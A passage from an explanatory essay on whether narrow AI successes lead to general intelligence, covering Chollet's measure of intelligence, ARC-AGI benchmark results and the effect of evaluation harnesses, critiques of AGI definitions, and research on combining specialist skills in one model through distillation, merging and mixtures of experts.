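Mitchell adds that people are poor judges of which tasks are hard for computers. Chess is hard for people and fairly easy for computers, while seeing and moving around are easy for a one-year-old and hard for computers. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. DeepMind described Go as one of "the most challenging of domains", and the psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades would be much harder for a machine.

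The conclusion is only about what a narrow success proves. General AI could still be possible, and a narrow system might even contain something useful for building it.

### The record since 2021

Of Mitchell's three examples (Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3), only GPT-3 grew into a general system. Its successors include GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the people who called GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence had a better case than she allowed.

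A defender of Mitchell could reply that GPT-3 was never narrow. OpenAI trained it on one task, predicting the next piece of text, but it could translate, do arithmetic and write stories.

AlphaGo is a fairer test because it could only play Go. Developers later used a similar cycle of search, checking and training in reasoning language models, so a narrow success did contribute to general systems. But the cycle became useful for general systems only after other researchers had built language models in a separate line of work. That fits the conclusion of Mitchell's argument, because in 2016 nobody could have inferred from the match against Lee Sedol that AlphaGo's methods would help a chatbot with mathematics.

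The premise about common sense has held up worst. Dreyfus thought common sense was the obstacle that kept stopping AI, but Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, full marks for it on written questions such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. Mitchell's warning about the names of tests still applies, since the model may have been trained on hundreds of accounts of broken bottles.

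### Skill and intelligence

Chess and Go once seemed to require general intelligence, and narrow systems then mastered both. One response is that neither game ever required it. But if critics say this after every success, no result could refute their view, so they need to name in advance an achievement that would count against it.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, offered a principled way to do this. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that a developer can buy almost any amount of skill at a task with enough data or built-in knowledge. Skill is what intelligence produces, and he wants to measure how efficiently a system produces it. His definition of intelligence is skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks, taking account of three things:

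- **Priors** are what the system knows before it starts, including anything its engineers built in.
- **Experience** is the data or practice it gets.
- **Generalization difficulty** is how far the tasks differ from what it has already met.

Suppose two people learn a card game and end up playing equally well, one after ten hands and the other after ten thousand. They would get the same score on a test of skill, but the first would score far higher on Chollet's measure of intelligence, provided that neither had played a similar game before. AlphaGo resembles the second player, because it practised on far more games than Lee Sedol could have played.

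Chollet doesn't share all of Mitchell's doubts. He describes the history of AI as slow progress along a spectrum of generalization, but he rejects skill as a measure of how far a system has moved along it.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. In practice, outsiders also can't properly measure a commercial model's priors or experience, because they know little about what it was trained on.

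Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of small puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old answers shouldn't help. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5%.

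Some of that improvement may reflect skill gained from training data rather than greater general intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, thinks the leading models have trained on large numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Gemini 3, while solving a puzzle, used the number code that ARC assigns to colours, although the foundation's prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

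A much smaller system provides more direct evidence, because it is narrow but did well on a test that Chollet designed to measure general intelligence. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a model with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data, solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip. The result is the company's own, and the model scored only about 17% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

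### ARC-AGI-3

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to make it harder to achieve high scores through extensive training. It consists of 135 simple video games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. With no explanation of the controls or the goal, the player has to experiment to work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

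The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. They contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The foundation also rejected levels that a program pressing keys at random could win more than once in 10,000 tries.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. This is what the foundation means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored only 48%.

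The score depends on the number of actions. For each level a model completes, it gets

(human actions ÷ model's actions)<sup>2</sup>

where the human figure is roughly the median for the people who finished that level. If people need ten actions and the model needs 20, it scores 25% for the level. Later levels count for more, and there is a small bonus for beating the human figure. Because of the squaring, a score of 50% doesn't mean that a model solved half the games.

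Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score at launch, 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The April revision of the paper uses a somewhat easier human baseline and puts Claude Opus 4.6 first, with 0.50%. Slowness alone doesn't explain these scores, because the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as people need, and a model that finished every level just within that limit would score about 4%.

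Newer models at first did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

### Two harnesses, two scores

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day. The difference between the two scores comes from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers.

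OpenAI had complained in July about the official harness, which discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model had to work out the game afresh each time from its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarized old material instead of losing it. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

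The foundation had good reason to use a plain harness. It had seen researchers write software that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Such a gain reflects the researchers' ingenuity more than the model's ability. But Chollet accepted OpenAI's main point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considers settings fair if all customers can use them and nobody developed them for the test.

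The foundation therefore ran Astra both ways. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter keeps its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, as OpenAI's own products do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
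|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with no reasoning, so in these games memory mattered more than extra reasoning. In the Standard harness, Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none. Perhaps a model that reasons in private writes less in its notes, and then loses the reasoning.

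The better figure for comparing companies is 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the other harness. The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers didn't forget their thoughts after every move. The foundation still believes a future AGI should be able to manage with notes alone.

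With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI's launch announcement quotes Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, as saying that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. The foundation had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. It calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite endings. On 28 October, EconoTimes (2026) still gave the same two scores for Astra.

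ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of what Chollet defined. It counts a model's actions within a game, which is a good measure of the experience the model needed there, but not any practice on similar games during training. Developers have known the format since the 2025 previews.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes some evidence that such practice helped Opus 5. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below the older model in a game that combined rules in an unusual way. The designer of Witness thinks this fits training on the genre, although his test can't show what Anthropic did. ARC Prize credits better reasoning. Both explanations could be true, and the same doubt applies to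 Astra.

Efficiency also looks different when measured by cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Astra's result is still hard to reconcile with a strong version of the first-step fallacy. In another experiment, the foundation let Astra write and run code, and it built tools for each game. For one maze it wrote a route-finder, then added a program for combat and another for predicting the guards' patrols. A general model was therefore producing narrow systems as it needed them, the reverse of the progression from narrow to general that Dreyfus and Mitchell were arguing about.

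### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, published in February 2026, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, criticize the idea of general intelligence and call human generality an illusion. They argue that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that we feel general because we can't perceive what we are unable to do. For example, Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but he is bad at chess compared with a cheap computer program.

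Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That's true, but most people who want AGI want a machine that can handle the problems people have, rather than all possible problems.

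The same gap weakens their mathematical argument. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, that no learning method is best for every problem, and add that a system spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. But if the list of tasks is finite, a general system can have enough energy for all of them. With 10,000 times a specialist's energy, it could cover 1,000 tasks and use ten times as much on each as the specialist does. Real tasks also have a lot in common, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure.

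They propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which is a system that could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's idea, but they refuse to call it general and don't want human performance as the standard.

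Goldfeder and colleagues reject the integration view only in part. They write that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the one that folds our laundry, because a system that does both is unlikely to match a specialist at either. But they allow an exception for a system that "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each task to a different part of itself. They also favour combining specialist modules into larger systems. A language model that calls AlphaFold for proteins and a robot controller for laundry would be one such system, and much of what Hassabis expects would also fit.

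Their goal is also very broad, since a system that can learn to beat people at anything people do would satisfy most definitions of AGI. In one respect the goal is less demanding than integration, because the system would have to beat Carlsen at chess but not Stockfish.

The paper mostly restates the integration view, with more emphasis on learning and on separate parts. The disagreement is about whether one set of shared parameters can hold many skills at a specialist's level, and Goldfeder and colleagues ran no experiment to test this.

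Their own measure also needs more work. Testing speed of adaptation "at any task humans can do" would require an endless list of tests, which is their criticism of other definitions. They also include tasks beyond human ability only if they are useful, but don't define "useful". Measured by the number of actions it takes, Astra now adapts faster than most people to one family of games, but someone would still have to show the same for other tasks, such as bookkeeping or nursing.

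### One ability or many

Critics and enthusiasts both make assumptions about how abilities are related. A gain in mathematics is a sign of progress in every field if all fields draw largely on the same ability, but if they draw on many separate abilities, each needs its own evidence.

Psychologists have studied the question in people for over a century. They give many people many tests and use factor analysis to see which scores rise and fall together. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, which suggests a common factor. Below this factor are broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and below those are many narrower ones.

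AI systems show something similar. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that a variety of AI capabilities correlate strongly with the amount of computing used in training.

The correlation between chatbots' scores on different tests is weaker evidence for a single ability than it looks. Newer phones tend to have better cameras, screens and battery life than older ones because manufacturers improve everything at once, but a better camera does nothing for the battery. AI companies also improve many abilities at once when they train a larger model on more data of every kind. A sample of chatbots also leaves out systems like Stockfish, which would score at the top in chess and zero in everything else.

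Factor analysis relies on differences between systems, so an ability on which every model scores zero doesn't affect the result. A set of models could therefore show a strong common factor and still share a serious weakness.

The scores in *A Definition of AGI* show why this matters. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from the leading psychological theory of human intelligence, adapt human tests for each, and give each ability ten points:

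| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Seven of the ten scores rose between the two models, as a common factor would predict, but the other three didn't change. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged", and consider the inability to store new memories perhaps the biggest obstacle to AGI. Their website gives scores for the same two models, both of which are now well behind the best.

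Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that developers can hide a model's weakness by using one of its strengths to compensate. For instance, a model that can't store memories can reread a long record of its past work, which is roughly what OpenAI's settings let Astra do in ARC-AGI-3. That was enough for a short video game, but they doubt it would be enough for a job that takes weeks.

The total depends heavily on how the scores are combined. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new should count as generally intelligent, however many points it earns elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a simple average lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to zero. Hendrycks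 and colleagues themselves advise reporting the whole profile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that their definition requires a system to match an educated adult in all ten abilities, so neither model comes close to qualifying.

The ARC Prize Foundation explains the unevenness more simply. It says reasoning models do well where they have enough knowledge of a field and a program can check their answers exactly. The strengths and gaps would then mostly reflect what companies have trained for, and each gap would close only when someone funds the work to close it. By contrast, the foundation says, human reasoning isn't bound by knowledge of a field. That seems too strong, since a chess master reasons much better about chess than about plumbing.

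Comparing finished models can't settle whether abilities are connected, because companies change many things at once. A better test is to give one model more training in a single field and see whether its other skills improve, stay the same or get worse.

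## Can one model hold many specialist skills without loss?

Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, ran a test of this kind. They took a general model that handles text and images, made copies of it and gave each copy extra training in a different field. Three of the copies trained only on their own field. The table shows how far their scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, moved from those of the original model:

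| Copy trained on | Science and maths | Questions about images | Reading documents | Finding items on a screen | Understanding physical surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and maths | **+14.6** | +3.8 | +5.7 | −35.4 | +0.5 |
| Questions about images | +4.8 | **+8.2** | −15.2 | +9.1 | +1.4 |
| Physical surroundings | −7.7 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +8.7 | **+5.0** |

All three copies improved in their own field, and two of them gained even more on the screen tasks. Outside their own fields, six of the twelve scores clearly rose, three hardly moved and three fell. The falls were larger than the rises. The worst took the science copy from 51.3 to 15.9 at finding buttons and menus on a screen. (Part of that may be a matter of format, since a model that stops giving coordinates in the expected form will fail even when it has found the right button.)

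Researchers call the gains transfer and the losses interference. To build one model with all five skills, a developer has to keep the gains and avoid the losses.

### Why one skill can damage another

Both effects arise because a network's skills share parameters. At each training step, an algorithm calculates which way to adjust every parameter to reduce the error on the current examples. The same adjustments can help one task and harm another.

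Take a toy model with two parameters. Suppose the best direction for maths is (2, 1), for programming (1, 2) and for poetry (−2, 1). A small step of 0.1 in the maths direction changes the parameters by (0.2, 0.1). To estimate the effect on a task, multiply this change by the task's own best direction, entry by entry, and add the results:

- **Maths:** 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.5, so the error falls by about 0.5.
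- **Programming:** 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4, so the error falls by about 0.4.
- **Poetry:** 0.2 × (−2) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.3, so the error rises by about 0.3.

The training directions for maths and programming are aligned, so training on maths also gives programming most of the same benefit. Training on maths and poetry together still improves both, even though their directions are partly opposed. The two directions add up to (0, 2), and a step of 0.1 along that reduces each error by 0.2, which is less than half the progress either task would make alone. If the two directions were exactly opposite, they would cancel out and neither task would improve.

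Real models have billions of parameters, so training on one task can interfere less with the others. Two random directions in that many dimensions are almost perpendicular, and a step along one barely changes the position along the other. But the updates for different tasks don't point in random directions, and the screen scores above show that a large model can still lose a skill.

The damage can be worst when a developer trains a model on one task after another, and the resulting loss of earlier skills is called catastrophic forgetting. If the toy model finishes its maths training and then trains only on poetry, every step makes its maths worse, with no maths examples to correct the loss. Training continues until the model's poetry stops improving, however much maths ability it has lost by then.

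Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, measured a milder case. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model on following instructions, then on maths and finally on software engineering. By the end, the model had 98% of the instruction-following specialist's improvement but only 57% of the maths specialist's. Its maths got worse during the software training. The model retained the first skill better than the second, so retention seems to depend on how well two fields fit together as well as on the order of training.

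### Gato

DeepMind's Gato was the first large test of whether one network could hold hundreds of very different skills. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained the 1.2-billion-parameter transformer on 604 tasks. It used the same parameters to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, so the team had to turn every kind of data into tokens:

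- **Text** became word fragments from a list of 32,000.
- **Images** became square patches of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order.
- **Button presses** became whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- **Robot movements and joint readings** are continuous, so the team squeezed each value onto a scale from −1 to 1, cut the scale into 1,024 equal steps and gave each step its own number.

Gato then learned to predict the next token, as a language model does, but only its predictions of text and actions counted towards its training error. When it controlled a robot, it received the latest camera images and joint readings, generated the next movement one token at a time, and received new images after the arm had moved.

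Games and control tasks made up about 85% of Gato's training data. DeepMind recorded most of this data from specialist agents it had trained by reinforcement learning in each environment, and found it best to keep only attempts that reached at least 80% of the specialist's top sustained score. Gato was trained to imitate those recordings and did no reinforcement learning of its own, so it was already an attempt to distil many specialists into one model.

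Reed and colleagues scored Gato on each simulated task using a scale where 0 meant random actions and 100 meant the specialist's performance. Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It scored above 80 on 35 of 45 simulated robot-arm tasks, but above 90 on only three. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, which is a much lower standard than beating every human. The single-game specialists that supplied its data still outperformed it. Its conversation was often superficial or wrong.

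The most useful comparison is with a second network of Gato's size that the team trained only on Atari. It beat the average human on 44 of 51 games, and on the other seven, the specialists it imitated were below average too. A network of that size could therefore hold nearly all the Atari skill in the specialists' recorded play. Gato, which spent about a fifth of its training on Atari, held far less. The experiment can't show whether this was because other tasks interfered or because Gato had too little Atari training. Reed and colleagues had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time, and thought a larger version might do better.

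Evidence of transfer was mixed. The team kept four tasks out of the training data, then gave smaller versions of Gato a few demonstrations of each. Pretraining on all the other data worked best for balancing a pole and for a simulated assembly task. For a task in a 3D maze, pretraining on other mazes was enough. In Atari boxing, a network with no pretraining did better than any pretrained one, perhaps because the game looks so unlike the rest of the data. Pretraining on only text and images improved performance in the maze but worsened it on the assembly task.

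The results with a robot arm were more encouraging. The only block stacking in Gato's training data was red on blue. After further training on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, plus some simulated ones, it succeeded at the new task 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained on that task from scratch. But Gato needed this further training for each new task. Including a demonstration in the prompt made no significant difference in early tests, probably because Gato could only process 1,024 tokens at once.

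DeepMind then applied the same training method to robotics alone. *RoboCat* (2023) describes an agent for 253 tasks, 13 of which it learned after its main training.

### Training specialists and distilling them

Language-model developers now start with a general model, make specialists from it and then combine them again. The idea grew out of a simpler one. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled the long reasoning of one R1 model into its general model. A year later, the company did this with many fields at once:

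1. DeepSeek started from one pretrained model and made a copy for each field.
2. It trained each copy by reinforcement learning on that field's tasks. Six of the fields were maths, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and web search. Others covered writing and general questions.
3. The specialists wrote training examples, and the final model learned to imitate them.

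*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the final model was only slightly worse than the specialists after the third step, and that further reinforcement learning on a mixture of fields effectively closed the gap.

The advantage for developers is partly practical. A maths team can choose its own rewards and settings, and if its training run fails, the programming team doesn't have to start again.

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, changed the third step for its MiMo models. The student model writes its own answer to each question, and the specialist for that field scores every token. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) calls this multi-teacher on-policy distillation, where "on-policy" means the model learns from its own current outputs. DeepSeek soon adopted a version of it, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that distillation from more than ten specialists entirely replaced the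 mixed round of reinforcement learning.

Other developers use similar methods. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as examples, and *Micius-Flash* (2026) applies the method to an engineering model with four teachers.

At each position in its answer, the student gives every possible next token a probability, p. The specialist reads the same text and gives its own probability, q. Training reduces the average, over all positions, of

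Σ p × log(p ÷ q)

where the sum runs over all the tokens that could come next. The result is zero when the two agree completely, and grows when the student favours tokens that the specialist thinks unlikely. Mathematicians call it the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the student gives each a probability of 0.5 while the specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is

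0.5 × log(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.51

with natural logarithms. Training will make the student more like the specialist by raising the first probability and lowering the second. An answer of 1,000 tokens gives the student 1,000 such corrections. Ordinary reinforcement learning would often give it just one, for whether the final answer was right.

The student trains on its own outputs because it makes mistakes the specialist wouldn't. If a maths specialist never drops a minus sign, its solutions never show how to notice and correct that mistake, so a student that only imitates them has no guidance after dropping one. *ME-VLM* (2026) makes this argument for querying the specialists on the student's own text, and uses the method for a model that also plans physical tasks.

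Xiaomi has since resumed some mixed training. It first trained its latest models with reinforcement learning on many fields together, with coding making up 68% of the tasks, and then added other fields through distillation. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) explains that the added fields include game development and scientific research, where it is hard to write a program that checks the work. Specialist models in such fields can learn from written demonstrations instead of rewards. DeepSeek replaced mixed training with distillation just as Xiaomi was combining the two, and neither choice looks settled.

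### How much the student keeps

Ma and colleagues compared the main methods on the same 30-billion-parameter model. The table shows how much of each specialist's improvement the combined model kept. A score of 0% means it was no better than the model before specialist training, and 100% means it matched the specialist.

| Method | Maths | Following instructions | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
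| Distillation on the student's own outputs | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning on all fields together | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Adding up the specialists' parameter changes | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| Imitating the specialists' outputs | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| One field after another | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |

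Distillation on the student's own outputs had the best average and the most even results, but some of its six-point lead may come from using more computing in total than mixed training. In two of the fields, the student needed only about 25,000 to 30,000 practice answers to reach its best level, while mixed training took at least 150,000 in each. But each specialist had already used at least 150,000 of its own.

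Some of the differences are also small enough to be due to chance. On the software test, the student solved 50.4% of the 500 problems and the specialist 51.2%, a difference of four problems. Each model attempted each problem once, so chance could move either score by about four percentage points.

Xiaomi's full-size model gives a wider range of tests. The table includes those where the company used a separate specialist:

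| Test | Student before | Specialist | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (school maths contest) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT 2025 (harder maths contest) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench (customer service) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecoms | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
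| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student slightly beat the specialist on five of the seven tests, but on web search it gained less than a third of the specialist's advantage. In five further tests, the "specialist" was a copy of the student, so the aim was mainly to avoid losing performance. The creative writing score still fell from 90.1 to 86.2. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*'s own results for search and creative writing contradict its claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's peak performance "across all domains".

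Ma and colleagues later reported results for the same model, but included only specialists trained by reinforcement learning. This left out search, where the specialist had learned by imitation and the student's loss was largest. They also added a test of following instructions, on which the student scored 2.2 points below the specialist.

Xiaomi has tried to limit such losses. According to the review *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), Xiaomi trained its next model, MiMo-V2.5, with a frozen copy of the student as one of the teachers. The copy kept the student close to its existing abilities on questions where the other teachers might have weakened them.

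Chang and colleagues found a small but fairly consistent loss when they combined five specialists, including the three in the first table, into one model. The combined model scored between 1.4 and 1.9 points below the best specialist in four fields and 1.1 points above it in the fifth. Although the science copy's score on screen tasks had collapsed, the combined model scored 78.3 on them, compared with 51.3 for the original model.

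One model can hold at least about five specialist skills, usually with small losses, at least when the specialists are versions of the same model. A company that sells a general assistant would probably accept a loss of one or two points to run one model instead of five. The loss matters more if the aim is to match the best system in every field.

### Teachers from the same family

The specialists in these experiments are language models, which are very different from AlphaFold or Stockfish. They and the student started as copies of the same model, and this shared origin is important.

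Ma and colleagues replaced the maths specialist that taught their student model with Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that was better at maths but had a different training history. Before distillation, the student scored 54.5% on a 2026 maths contest. Its score fell to 51.6% with one form of the training objective and to 0.4% with another. Because the two models were too different, the larger one gave low probabilities to much of what the student wrote. The student therefore learned mainly what to avoid, and its training became unstable.

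The objective also assumes that teacher and student choose from the same list of tokens. ME-VLM suggests first converting the outputs of mismatched models to a common format. A developer could turn Stockfish's evaluations into probabilities for each move, much as researchers did when they trained a chess transformer on those evaluations. AlphaFold would be harder, because it outputs the positions of atoms rather than probabilities for the next word of an answer.

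These experiments support the claim that a general model can combine the skills of several specialized versions of itself, which is narrower than the claim people usually make about integration. No one has tested whether a general model could also hold a skill as strong as Stockfish's chess without losing any of its other skills.

### Does training in one field help another?

If training in one field reliably improved others, a developer wouldn't need a specialist for every skill. Whether it does depends partly on the training method. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared models that learned maths by reinforcement learning with models that learned it by imitating worked solutions. Those trained by reinforcement learning became much better at maths and also improved at other tasks, including some that don't need reasoning. Those trained by imitation often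 got worse at non-reasoning tasks.

The study looked inside the models for an explanation. Reinforcement learning had barely changed their internal representations and had altered the probabilities of only a handful of tokens, all relevant to the task. Imitation had shifted the representations more and altered the probabilities of many tokens unrelated to maths. This makes sense, because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers and only has to make the good ones more likely, while a model trained by imitation must also learn someone else's way of writing. On-policy distillation also uses the student's own answers, which may be one reason it causes so little damage.

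It may also explain the losses described at the start of this section. Chang and colleagues trained their copies first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, so the imitation may have caused most of them. They didn't report scores after each stage that would show whether it did.

Transfer also depends on the field. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) introduced Guru, a set of training problems in maths, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables. The researchers trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters and tested them in all six fields. The models readily improved in maths, programming and science even when the training problems came from other fields.

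Models have already trained on a lot of maths, code and science before this stage, so the researchers think the extra training mostly draws out abilities the models already have. If so, transfer will be weakest in unfamiliar fields, where developers would most want it. The researchers conclude that reasoning skills learned by reinforcement learning are more specific to a field than people had thought. They also found that choosing problems by difficulty helped in the field being trained but reduced the benefit to other fields.

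Larger training runs have given more hopeful results. Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2-Flash to fix software in about 120,000 practice environments, and reports that the model also improved at other agent tasks, maths and general reasoning. For MiMo-V2.6, the company tested a narrower transfer, between coding harnesses. Training the model to code in four simple harnesses raised its average score in three unfamiliar ones from about 50% to 66%. That is useful to customers, but switching coding harnesses is a much smaller change than going from coding to biology.

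The Shanghai AI Laboratory tried to teach scientific skills directly to Intern-S1, a general model that handles text and images (*Intern-S1*, 2025). The lab used reinforcement learning on more than 1,000 kinds of task. Each kind has its own form of feedback, such as a checked answer or a judged one, and the training system converts them all into a single reward. The team says that Intern-S1 led the open models of its time on scientific reasoning and stayed among the best on general reasoning. Its successor, *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), is larger, with about a trillion parameters.

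This is good evidence that adding scientific skills needn't make a model worse at other tasks. But the comparisons are with other general models, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model could be the best of these at chemistry questions and still predict reactions less accurately than a specialist program.

### Merging models and mixtures of experts

Developers can also combine specialists without further training by merging their parameters. If several specialists began as copies of one model, a developer can subtract the original model's parameters from each specialist's to find what its training changed. The developer can then add some share of each change to the original parameters.

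The results vary widely. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, averaging three specialists kept only 33% of their gains, about what you would expect if each contributed a third of its change. Adding the changes in better-chosen proportions kept 86%. Chang and colleagues merged five specialists with equal weight and closed 74% of the gap between the original model and the best specialists, before any distillation. They also cite Xie and colleagues, who found that merging recovered most of the gains for text models. Xie and colleagues also found that well-tuned imitation did as well as learning on the student's own outputs, which contradicts Ma and colleagues' ranking.

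Two of the five specialists that Chang and colleagues merged had first trained on several fields, and one of these, the specialist in reading documents, was already slightly better on average than the merged model. Part of the merge's apparent success therefore came from breadth that one specialist already had. Merging still provides a good starting point for distillation. After 50 steps, a student that started from the merged model averaged 69.8, compared with 66.5 for one that started from the original model.

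The "experts" in a mixture of experts are small blocks of parameters inside a single network. A component called the router chooses among them separately for each token at every layer. The name is misleading because it suggests a panel of specialists, such as a mathematician, a programmer and a biologist, who each answer the questions in their field.

The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 61 layers, each with 384 selectable experts plus one that every token uses. A router picks six of the 384 in each layer, so each token passes through 366 of the model's more than 23,000 selectable experts. This mainly reduces computation, since the model uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for any one token.

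DeepSeek trained all of these experts together without assigning them subjects. In the first three layers, a fixed formula assigns experts to tokens. Training also discourages the router from sending too much of one text to the same few experts, so a long proof can't just go to a "maths expert". Some experts may still handle particular kinds of text more often, but those kinds don't have to match any field a person would recognize.

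A mishap at Xiaomi suggests that the assignments can be quite loose. While the company was training MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the router began to neglect many experts. In one layer, the share that got very little work rose from 0.5% to 22% in 20 steps. Engineers restored the router's old settings and left everything else alone. The work spread out again, but the model's test scores stayed the same. If each expert had been the only one with a certain skill, the scores should have changed. (The company now freezes the router during reinforcement learning.)

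Mixtures of experts might reduce interference, because two tasks that use different experts change fewer of the same parameters. But they don't eliminate it. The model that lost much of its maths ability in Ma and colleagues' experiment was a mixture of experts, and so was the model whose science copy failed at screen tasks.

### A fair comparison

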